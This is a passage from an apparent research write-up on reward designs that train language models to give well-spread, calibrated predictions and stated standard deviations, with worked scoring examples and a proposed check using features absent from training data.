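The first term rewards closeness to the truth, and the second keeps the predictions from all becoming the same value. Each prediction gets credit for how much it raises the total. If the truth is 5 and the model predicts 3, 4 and 8, the 8 gets 0.36, as much as the 4, because it is the only prediction above the truth. The 3 gets 0.11. A reward based on squared error would have penalized the 8 most.

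On tasks involving code, molecules and artificial data, this produced better-calibrated spreads and more accurate predictions than training on each prediction separately. But a user has to sample many answers to see the spread.

The same kind of reward could train a stated standard deviation. Renda and colleagues already use the continuous ranked probability score, the measure behind Park and colleagues' reward, to grade the distributions that models state. Suppose a model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its average penalty is 0.28 if it states 0.5, 0.35 if it states 0.1 and 0.33 if it states 1. Such a reward would therefore discourage both GPT-4o's usual 0.1 and the 1 in N(0, 1).

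A model that nearly always states the same standard deviation would have the same problem as one that nearly always states 95%, so it would probably need a first stage like CalibSFT. After successful training, users could also no longer recognise missing knowledge by the stock answer N(0, 1). In Zou and Liu's benchmarks with real outcomes, the typical coefficient was about 0.25, so a well-trained model should state roughly N(0, 0.06) for an unnamed feature of that kind. Users would have to compare standard deviations across questions, and an experimenter could check those standard deviations with an anonymised control on features that were not in the training data.
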